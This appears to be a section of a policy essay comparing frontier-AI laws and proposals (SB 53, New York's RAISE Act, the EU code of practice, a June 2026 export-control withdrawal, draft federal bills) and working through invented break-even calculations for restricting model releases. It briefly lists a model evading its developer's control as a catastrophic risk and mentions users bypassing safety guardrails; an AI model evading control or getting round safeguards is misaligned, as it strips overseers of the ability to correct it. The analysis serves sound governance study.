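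## What laws and governments require to be shown

No law in force in California or the European Union caps the total danger that frontier models may add. California requires large developers to set, publish and follow their own limits, and New York will do the same from January 2027. In the EU, a company that signs the code of practice for general-purpose AI also agrees not to release a model until it has judged the risks acceptable. Developers don't need approval from any of these governments before releasing a model. The US federal government has no such law either, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

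### A risk that is foreseeable and material

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have done one of the following:

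- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A risk can be "foreseeable" even if nobody has shown that the harm is achievable. The harm doesn't have to be likely either, because only the risk has to be foreseeable. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the definition gives no numerical threshold. A developer that saw a one in a thousand chance of 10,000 deaths would have to decide for itself whether that risk was material.

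The cyber clause is narrower than the weapons clause. The definition covers a terrorist who gets expert weapons advice from a model, but it might not cover a criminal who uses a model to find software flaws and then directs the attack personally, because a human is overseeing the conduct.

The Act also partly settles what baseline a model should be compared against. It excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount its model's answers if a textbook gives similar information, but not if only a rival's chatbot does. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to actions a model takes as an agent.

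Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and how they review their assessments and safeguards before deploying a model. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries about internal use, normally every three months.

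The Act doesn't require a particular conclusion from any of these assessments. The developer of the hypothetical model with perfect exam scores could publish the scores, admit that it can't tell whether the model has crossed its threshold, and release the model the same day, if its own framework allows that.

SB 53 can affect a release mainly by requiring companies to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company has promised to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready and releases it without them, the state can seek civil penalties. This gives companies a reason to promise little. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, doesn't state how confident its advisory group must be that a model has crossed a threshold, so a court would struggle to find that a company had broken such a rule. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version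 and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company probably faces little legal risk under this rule if it honestly concludes from weak tests that its model is safe, but it faces more if it knows the tests were inconclusive and announces that it has ruled out the danger.

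### New York's change of wording

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The office and the Attorney General can both enforce parts of it against large developers (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*).

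The earlier text would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban but made more risks count. Under the earlier text, a developer would have been liable only if harm was a "probable consequence" of its activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that this standard is narrower than California's. A developer could have argued that hardly any disaster was a probable consequence of a release.

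CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* is a think-tank comparison of state bills with the EU's rules and company policies. It found that, up to June 2026, the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that became law largely mirrored what companies were already doing.

### The veto of SB 1047

The best-known bill that did not become law is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. An early draft came close to the "cannot be ruled out" standard: it exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties only if the developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability.

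Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but wrote that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He was not asking for proof that a catastrophe was achievable, since he agreed that the state should not wait for one before acting. He objected to the bill selecting models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that a smaller specialised model could be just as dangerous and escape the rules, and that the bill did not consider whether a large model was being used in a high-risk setting.

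According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was an attempt to put those recommendations into law. But SB 53 still selects models by computing power, the feature Newsom criticised, and covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legislature partly addressed this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review recent evidence every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the definitions.

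The demand for evidence therefore weakened the legal consequences much more than it improved the selection of models. That makes some sense, because a state needs less evidence to justify making a company publish its tests than to justify blocking its product. Published tests may also provide evidence for a stricter law later, but only if the tests are informative, and SB 53 lets companies choose which tests to run.

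### Europe's acceptance test

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harmful effects, so a provider can't dismiss a danger just because it hasn't happened yet. The code of practice sets out how a provider should deal with such risks, starting with identifying them. The provider must consider four: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These four appear as the risk tiers in OpenAI's governance framework. The provider must also look for other risks.

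Next, the provider analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. Finally, it compares the result with acceptance criteria it defined beforehand, usually as tiers of capability. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may work less well than expected. The provider may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

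On paper, this puts the burden of proof on the provider. A provider that can't tell whether its model has reached a dangerous tier hasn't shown that the risk is acceptable, and the safety margin should keep it from treating a doubtful result as a good one. California's law contains nothing comparable.

In practice the provider writes the criteria, runs the assessment and makes the decision, so a careless company could set a lenient standard and meet it. METR (2025) published an example framework that draws mainly on the code's safety chapter, but wrote that it did not believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels. This suggests that a company could go through all the steps without achieving their purpose. It doesn't prove that a compliant company can be unsafe, because METR also warned that the example might not fully comply with the code.

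Providers send the European Commission their frameworks and a report on each model, and the Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can request safeguards. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. A substantiated concern requires far less than a demonstration, so the Commission could act on a well-supported explanation of how a model could cause harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how.

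### Two models withdrawn in June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing and created a voluntary framework under which developers let federal agencies examine advanced models for national security risks. The agencies get access up to 30 days before release. That may be long enough to test whether a model can break into a simulated company network, but it is much too short for a laboratory trial like the one in Boston.

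Ten days later, on 12 June, the government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department applied the controls through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mills describes this as the first time the US had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

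Mills reports that the department sent the letter after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safety guardrails. That finding is a reason to doubt the safeguards, but the public can't tell from it what harm the models could cause without them. A jailbreak matters much more in a model that can help someone obtain a weapon than in one that can't. Without a stated capability threshold, outsiders also can't judge whether the government would have treated another company's model the same way, or what had changed by 1 July.

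Five Democratic senators complained in August about "opaque standards" for evaluating a model's national security risk, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reports that the White House later shared an outline of the review framework with a few technology companies but not with the public, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. The government could publish the standard it applies and still reasonably keep detailed accounts of jailbreaks secret, since those would help people use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis of the executive order, argues more generally that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI results entirely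 on "institutional faith".

### An imminent risk, shown to a court

On 16 October 2026, Politico published the terms of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, DC, would make the decision.

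These numbers are almost the same as those in SB 53, but "imminent" replaces "material", which makes the test far harder to meet. Suppose a model creates a 5% chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is an expected 500 deaths a year, which almost anyone would call material. But the chance of an attack on any given day is about 0.014%, and on most days nobody could point to an attack about to happen.

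Much depends on how a judge would read the word. If the risk only has to begin at release, a model with a proven dangerous capability might qualify. If the disaster itself has to be close, biological weapons would rarely qualify, because an attacker may need months to make one. The government would then have to wait until someone had nearly finished a weapon, when withdrawing the model might no longer help.

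The draft does provide a way to gather evidence. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This rule prevents the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again may still be reluctant to report unfavorable results.

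Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The June withdrawal supports him, since the Commerce Department acted without first persuading a judge. But it also supports Anthropic's side. A government that can remove a product by letter, without having to publish its reasons, could do so by mistake or to punish a company it dislikes, and a hearing before a judge is the usual protection against both.

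Anthropic confirmed that the draft bill was its own and described its contents as sensible policies it had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the bill after the backlash. Anthropic called the wording on overriding state laws imprecise, but not the imminence requirement.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a model was dangerous, although the company restricted Claude Opus 4 without showing that it was dangerous. The two positions are consistent, because a government needs more justification to ban a model than a company needs to take its own precautions. But adding a filter is also a much smaller step than blocking a model, and the draft could have let the government require filters on weaker evidence.

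### Hazard levels set by agencies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal from November, would shift responsibility for defining danger from companies to federal agencies. Federal standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. The Washington Sun hosts the document, which names no sponsor.

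Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards match the level. The proposal compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants. Defence contractors would face further duties, including independent testing before deployment, and could be liable if they hid serious risks.

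The proposal models its levels on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and on laboratory biosafety levels. Those systems work partly because officials can measure what they classify. An inspector can measure the radioactive material in a building, and a laboratory usually knows which organism it is growing. Nobody can similarly measure how much a model would help a novice make a weapon. The agencies would have to rely on the same tests that have left Anthropic and OpenAI unsure about their own models, although examiners with access to classified threat information might design better ones.

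The agencies would also test the levels against real incidents. This is useful for cyberattacks, which are common, but there has been no AI-assisted pandemic to test against.

The proposal doesn't specify how sure the agencies must be before they assign a level, which level applies when the evidence is inconclusive, or whether examiners could stop a release. A cautious answer to all three would fit its argument that waiting for an incident is too late for prevention, but the drafters would have to write that answer into a law. Otherwise the agencies could have the same problem as Anthropic's old policy, which defined clear levels but gave no reliable way to tell when a model had reached one.

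### The same evidence under different burdens

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, another federal proposal, uses SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" (Office of Representative Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers to judge whether each company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). By early December, Representative Trahan had revised the bill, and it had two serious rivals, both published that week. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would give a new regulator the power to block dangerous models, and that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before any release of an advanced model.

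The table applies these rules to the model with perfect exam scores, assuming that nobody can show anything more about it.

| Rule | Who must show what | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer reports its assessment under its own thresholds | Released, unless the developer's own framework forbids it |
| EU code of practice | The provider determines that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Held back or restricted until the provider can make that determination |
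| Anthropic's draft bill | The government shows a court a foreseeable, imminent risk | Released |
| Hazard-level proposal | Agencies assign a level | Unclear, because the proposal has no rule for inconclusive evidence |
| MONITOR Act | The developer obtains approval | Held back until the regulator approves it |

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose companies build 100 models, ten dangerous and 90 harmless. Testing gives a clear and correct answer for 60% of each kind, so it identifies six dangerous models, clears 54 harmless ones, and leaves 40 undecided, four of them dangerous.

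| Who bears the burden | Models released | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 94 | 4 | 0 |
| Developer | 54 | 0 | 36 |

Both rows use the same evidence and differ only in what happens to the 40 undecided models. Putting the burden of proof on developers stops four dangerous releases but also holds back 36 harmless models, or nine for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if one dangerous release could start a pandemic and the harmless models wait only a few weeks for better tests, but not if the likely harm is modest or the wait has no end. Better testing makes the choice matter less. If tests gave a clear answer for 90% of models, only ten would remain undecided, one of them dangerous.

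One argument for putting the burden of proof on the government is that a developer can't prove a negative, so a hostile or overcautious regulator could always demand another test. That could hold back models that might help doctors, or help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. Another is that officials are less likely to make arbitrary decisions if they must give reasons that a judge can examine, an argument that has been stronger since June.

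One argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the test results and the staff who know its weaknesses, while the government sees only what they choose or are forced to share. If the government must prove danger, a developer benefits from skipping tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made a related argument to the Senate in September. Citing the summer's incidents with AI agents, they said companies could not be trusted to set the rules for their own products, and asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

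Lawyers divide the burden of proof into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade the decision-maker, and a law can give these duties to different parties. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators discussed something similar in September, when they considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer would have to produce thorough tests, and the government would still need to persuade a court before imposing a lasting ban. This would remove the incentive to test carelessly without requiring anyone to prove a model harmless. It doesn't settle what should happen to a model while the court is deciding.

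While a court is deciding whether the government can block a release, whether the release goes ahead should depend on whether the developer can reverse it. If the model is offered only as a service, it may be acceptable to release it with safeguards. If the developer has published the weights, a later court victory for the government would do little to undo the release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in regulation, separately from a power to stop a model. A law could make the same distinction by putting the burden of proof on the government for models offered as a service and on the developer for published weights.

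## How the standard of feasibility changes release decisions

A developer that has to decide before the evidence is conclusive may restrict a harmless model, which deprives users of something useful without making anyone safer, or it may release a dangerous one. With its existing tests, it can make the second mistake less often only by making the first more often.

The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Doctors face the same problem when they don't know whether a patient has a disease. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, describe a rule that Pauker and Kassirer proposed almost 50 years ago. The doctor compares the expected harm of treating with that of not treating, and works out how probable the disease must be to justify treatment. A developer can make the same calculation when deciding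 whether to limit a model's release.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the dangerous capability is real and C the cost of restricting the model. Let H be the expected harm if the capability is real and the model is unrestricted, and r the share of that harm the restriction prevents. H already allows for the chance that nobody attempts an attack, so a 1% chance of a disaster costing 2,500 units counts as 25. The expected costs are

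release: pH

restrict: C + p(1 − r)H

Restricting is cheaper when

p > C / (rH)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 2, H is 25 and r is 80%. If the capability is real, the restriction prevents 20 units of harm, so the break-even probability is 2/20, or 10%.

The developer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that its model has the capability, so it would release the model. It then runs a test that capable models pass 90% of the time and other models pass 40% of the time. If the model passes, the probability becomes

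(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 10.6%

The developer should now restrict the model, although the odds are still more than eight to one that it is harmless. The evidence falls far short of demonstrating the capability. To be 95% confident that the capability is real, the developer would need to see the model pass eight independent tests of this quality, and tests of the same skill are rarely independent.

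The result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often capable models pass than harmless ones. Here it is 90/40, or 2.25. If harmless models passed 45% of the time instead of 40%, the probability would rise only to 9.5% and the developer should release the model. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) makes the same point about evidence in court. Evidence found in only one harmful case in 100 is still strong if it is found in only one harmless case in 1,000. A developer that reports a pass on a difficult test should therefore also report how often much weaker models pass it.

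The share of harm that a restriction prevents is also hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that technical safeguards don't reliably prevent harmful behaviour and that evidence of their effectiveness is limited. If the restriction in the example prevents only 40% of the harm, the break-even probability doubles to 20%. A model at 10.6% falls below that, so the developer should look for a more effective restriction instead of imposing this one. AISI has proposed setting thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness for a given level of risk, which would replace some of the guesswork.

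### Each standard as a fixed cut-off

Each standard of feasibility amounts to a fixed cut-off for p. The table gives an illustrative cut-off for each standard, and the ratio of harm prevented to cost (rH / C) at which that cut-off would be right.

| Standard | Cut-off for p | Harm prevented per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be ruled out | 5% | 20 |
| Plausible | 10% | 10 |
| More likely than not | 50% | 2 |
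| Demonstrated | 95% | 1.05 |

The figure for plausibility is the loosest, because a path can be credible and still improbable. The figure for demonstration implies that this standard gives the right answer only when a restriction would do almost as much harm as it would prevent, which is hard to believe of a filter that might stop a pandemic. Kaplow makes the same criticism of courts, arguing that conventional rules on the burden of proof ignore the consequences for social welfare, which should determine how strong the evidence must be.

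A fixed cut-off is still defensible, because p and H are guesses and the people making them often have an interest in the answer. A company that lowers its estimate from 10.6% to 9% may release its model, and no outsider could prove the lower figure wrong. Companies can also benefit from exaggerating the danger. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government powers to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of protecting its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

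Experts with no stake in the outcome can also guess badly. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease, and doctors at least have records of earlier patients to learn from. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds set in advance, decisions become more ad hoc and harder to hold anyone accountable for.

*Preponderance of Evidence*, an economic analysis of negligence cases, offers some support for a fixed standard. It finds that the common-law test of "more likely than not" gives people the strongest incentive to take care, even when the evidence is imperfect and the parties who hold it may distort it. This is relevant to AI because developers hold most of the evidence about their models. But the analysis concerns lawsuits brought after someone has been harmed, and no company could compensate the victims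 of a pandemic. The analysis therefore doesn't justify a 50% cut-off for deciding whether to release a model.

A fixed rule can also take severity into account. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites engineering standards for car electronics and aircraft software, which specify how rigorous the safety work must be for each level of risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

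*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is bad at accounting for harms that nobody can quantify. The paper discusses an alternative called robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the method, that the developer knows only that p lies between 2% and 20%, and that restriction would prevent 5 to 100 units of harm but forgo 2 units of benefit. Restricting the model could then be worse in expectation than releasing it by at most 1.9 units (2 − 0.02 × 5), while releasing it could be worse than restricting it by up to 18 units (0.20 × 100 − 2). A developer that wants to avoid the larger mistake should restrict the model, and no one has to agree on exact figures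 to reach this decision. Interested parties can still argue about the ranges, and the method remains largely untested for frontier AI.

Nixon and colleagues suggest another way to handle costs that people can't quantify. They start from the probability and calculate how many times as bad doing too little would have to be as doing too much for action to be justified. At a probability of 10.6%, it would have to be about 8.4 times as bad. A safety committee could probably agree that wrongly releasing a model would be at least that much worse than wrongly adding a filter, even if its members could never agree on a value for H.

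### Irreversible release

So far "restrict" has meant a single measure, but a developer can choose among several forms of release, which differ in both cost and harm. A developer can't recall published weights or, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes, effectively update their safeguards. For published weights, H therefore includes all the harm people could do with the model while it remains useful to them.

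The next table uses a new set of invented numbers. The last column gives the probability above which each form of release is better than the less restrictive one in the row above.

| Form of release | Cost of restriction | Harm if the capability is real | Better than the row above when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 0 | 100 | |
| Public service with filters | 2 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Vetted users only | 5 | 8 | 25% |
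| Withheld from everyone | 11 | 0 | 75% |

Using filters gives up 2 more units of value than publishing the weights and prevents 80 units of harm, so filters are worthwhile if the probability p that the capability is real exceeds 2.5%. Withholding the model from vetted users gives up 6 more units and prevents only 8, so p must exceed 75%. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate of p for most decisions. For example, a public service with filters is the best choice for any p between 5% and 20%.

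These numbers apply only if attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere. If comparable weights are already public, keeping these private might prevent only 4 units of harm instead of 80, which would raise the break-even probability from 2.5% to 50%.

Vetted access preserves more of a model's benefits than withholding it, because the users who benefit most can keep using it. It can also provide evidence about what skilled people manage to do with the model and which filters obstruct them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends logging what users ask and what the model does for them, so that developers can identify misuse after release as well as through tests beforehand. A limited release provides much less evidence about attackers, since vetting is meant to exclude them. A month without detected misuse among vetted users is therefore poor evidence that a public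 release would be safe.

### A head start for defenders

In cybersecurity, early access for defenders can reduce the harm as well as the cost. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release decision as a game in which a company decides when attackers and defenders get its new AI model, and the two sides then race to exploit or patch a set of software flaws. Defenders must find a flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only need to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch once that is public, and write an exploit.

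If both sides get the new AI model on the same day, both speed up, but attackers still have fewer steps to complete. If neither side gets it, both continue with the older generation. Defenders do best when they get the new model before attackers do. Landolt and colleagues conclude that, for such models, the order in which people get access matters more than the threshold for deployment.

A delay of a few weeks can matter. Suppose 10% of all users install a patch each week, and an attack does damage in proportion to the users who are still exposed. If attackers have a working exploit on the day the patch ships and use it every week, they do as much damage as 5.5 attacks on an unprotected population. If they get the exploit four weeks later, they do as much damage as 2.1 such attacks, or 62% less.

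Landolt and colleagues estimated how much AI helps each side by asking a panel of language models, so their numbers deserve little weight. The basic argument doesn't depend on those numbers, and at least one case is encouraging. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

The argument is much weaker for biology. Defenders can't patch the human body, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a browser. A few weeks of early access would help vaccine researchers, but it would not protect the public the way Mozilla's fixes protected Firefox users.

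### What restrictions cost defenders and scientists

If the developer had withheld the model from everyone, the 271 flaws in the Mozilla case would probably have gone unfixed for longer, and attackers might have found some of them first. C therefore includes a loss of security. The limits on Astra's public version similarly prevented some organisations from testing their own defences.

C also tends to rise as models improve, because a model that is better at finding flaws is more useful to defenders as well as more dangerous. If C and rH both double, the break-even probability stays the same, so a more capable model doesn't automatically justify restriction on weaker evidence.

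How much a filter burdens scientists depends mainly on how many legitimate requests it blocks. Suppose a service receives a million biology requests in a month, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that stops 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the others will block 90 dangerous requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. That may be justified if one of the 90 could have contributed to a pandemic. But a developer that counts only the filter's computing cost leaves out most of the burden on other people.

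The prospect of restrictions can also prevent useful work from starting. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, describes a trade-off between deterring harmful conduct and discouraging useful conduct. If regulators can restrict a model on slight evidence, a company may decide not to develop a specialised tool for vaccine research, and a count of blocked requests would not include that lost work.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

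Doctors can also order another test before deciding. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor does nothing, and above the upper one the doctor starts treatment without further tests. Between them, the doctor tests first.

A test is worth waiting for if it might change the decision and its expected benefit exceeds the loss from delay. In the first example, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous. If it releases the model without testing, the expected loss is 0.05 × 25, or 1.25 units. If it tests first and restricts the model only when the result indicates danger, the expected loss is 1.20. The test is therefore worth only 0.05 units before anyone knows the result, even though a result indicating danger would be enough to justify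 restriction. Most of the time, the test either confirms the decision to release or leads the developer to restrict a harmless model.

If harmless models passed a better test only 5% of the time instead of 40%, testing first would reduce the expected loss by about 0.7 units, to about 0.54. If each week of delay adds 0.1 units of loss, the developer should wait up to seven weeks for the better test but not even one week for the original.

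This favours quick tests that clearly separate capable models from others. Such tests are easier to find in cybersecurity than in biology. The Frontier Model Forum suggests simulating a whole attack only if cheaper tests are inconclusive.

A developer can often release a model as a service and continue testing, but it has more reason to wait before publishing weights. Even then, waiting is useful only if better evidence is coming. If nobody is running a trial, the developer accepts the downsides of a delay and learns nothing from it.

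### The incentives to test

A company's break-even probability can be much higher than society's. In the first example, restriction costs 2 units and prevents 20 units of harm. Suppose the company loses 1.5 of the 2 units in sales, but would have to pay for only 2 of the 20, because the rest would fall on the public. Its break-even probability is 1.5/2, or 75%, whereas society's is 10%. A rule that leaves the decision to the company will tend to produce too many releases, even if the company estimates p honestly.

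The standard of feasibility also affects how hard a company looks for danger. Under demonstrated achievability, a company can avoid finding a reason to restrict its model by skipping difficult tests. A plausibility standard reduces this incentive to test too little, but it may discourage threat modelling, because staff who write down a credible path to harm create a case against release.

If a company must rule out the capability, it has a strong incentive to test, but also to pick tests that make the model look safe. Suppose a dangerous model fails any given test 10% of the time by luck. A company that runs ten independent tests and publishes only the most reassuring result will be able to report a failure 65% of the time. Companies should therefore have to name their tests in advance and publish every result. Requiring companies to rule out the capability can also lead to too much testing.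 A nervous regulator might ask for another study to reduce p from 4% to 1%, even though a 10% cut-off would allow release at either figure.

Paying outside evaluators doesn't remove these incentives. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. The bill Anthropic circulated four months later had no licensing system for evaluators. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Such competition would seriously weaken any rule that relies on evaluators to find the danger.

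### Matching the standard to the measure

Doctors require stronger evidence for some treatments than for others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy. Under the same approach, a developer could add filters when a catastrophic capability is plausible, but would need much stronger evidence before withholding a model from everyone.

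Anthropic's June framework proposes that governments require large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks and publish the results, even if no one has first shown that a particular model is dangerous. A government could block a model if the company's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place. An agency could also act if a developer skipped the required tests or gave the evaluator too little time or access. This is a good way to counter the incentive to test too little, because a company couldn't keep its model on the market by failing to find out whether it was dangerous.

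The framework sets no numerical threshold for "significant" risk, and one of its options would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. If a lenient evaluator found no significant risk, officials with better intelligence about attackers might have to accept that conclusion. Anthropic presented this option as a protection against overreach, and it would be one, but it has a serious drawback if companies can choose their evaluators.

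OpenAI proposed a lighter arrangement in the same period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the two plans and notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block deployment. This restriction limits the damage from a mistaken evaluation, but it also means that a correct finding of extreme danger would not by itself stop a release.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act ties the evidence required to how long a restriction lasts. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Under the bill text from the Office of Representative Trahan, an order could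 also cover only certain users, uses or means of access. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

The time limits suit cybersecurity better than biology. OpenAI took 25 days to get from suspicion to a determination about Astra, a period that would fit within a provisional order. A laboratory trial that takes eight months would outlast a provisional order, a final order and one renewal, so the secretary would have to make new findings before the most useful evidence was available.

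The bill's main weakness is that even a provisional order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. The secretary could act on weaker evidence of such a risk, but could not order a cheap filter against a serious danger that was further off. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly criticizes it for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. Companies can object that the power is too strong, because no court could review a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional claims, and a company could lose weeks of sales to a mistake.

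The bill has a separate test for the outside verifiers who assess the largest developers. They would judge whether safeguards were good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the break-even rule, but it considers only the model as a whole, and the verifiers should also compare the costs and benefits of each additional safeguard. Under the bill's test, a model with benefits of 100 units and an expected harm of 40 would pass, even if a filter that cost 2 units could prevent 30 units of that harm.

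One general problem with graded standards is that small burdens can add up. If a developer adds ten filters on slight evidence, and each imposes a burden of 2 units, the total burden is 20 units, even though the developer never had to make a strong case. Regulators and companies would need to review the total burden from time to time and remove filters that better evidence no longer supports.

The other, more serious problem is that if withholding a model always requires strong evidence, regulators may be unable to act against the worst biological dangers, which nobody can safely demonstrate. The standard therefore has to depend on the severity of the harm as well as the severity of the measure. In the table of release options, withholding the model was worthwhile only above a probability of 75%. If the harm were ten times as great in every row, that threshold would fall to 7.5%, and a credible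 path to a pandemic might be enough evidence to withhold the model.
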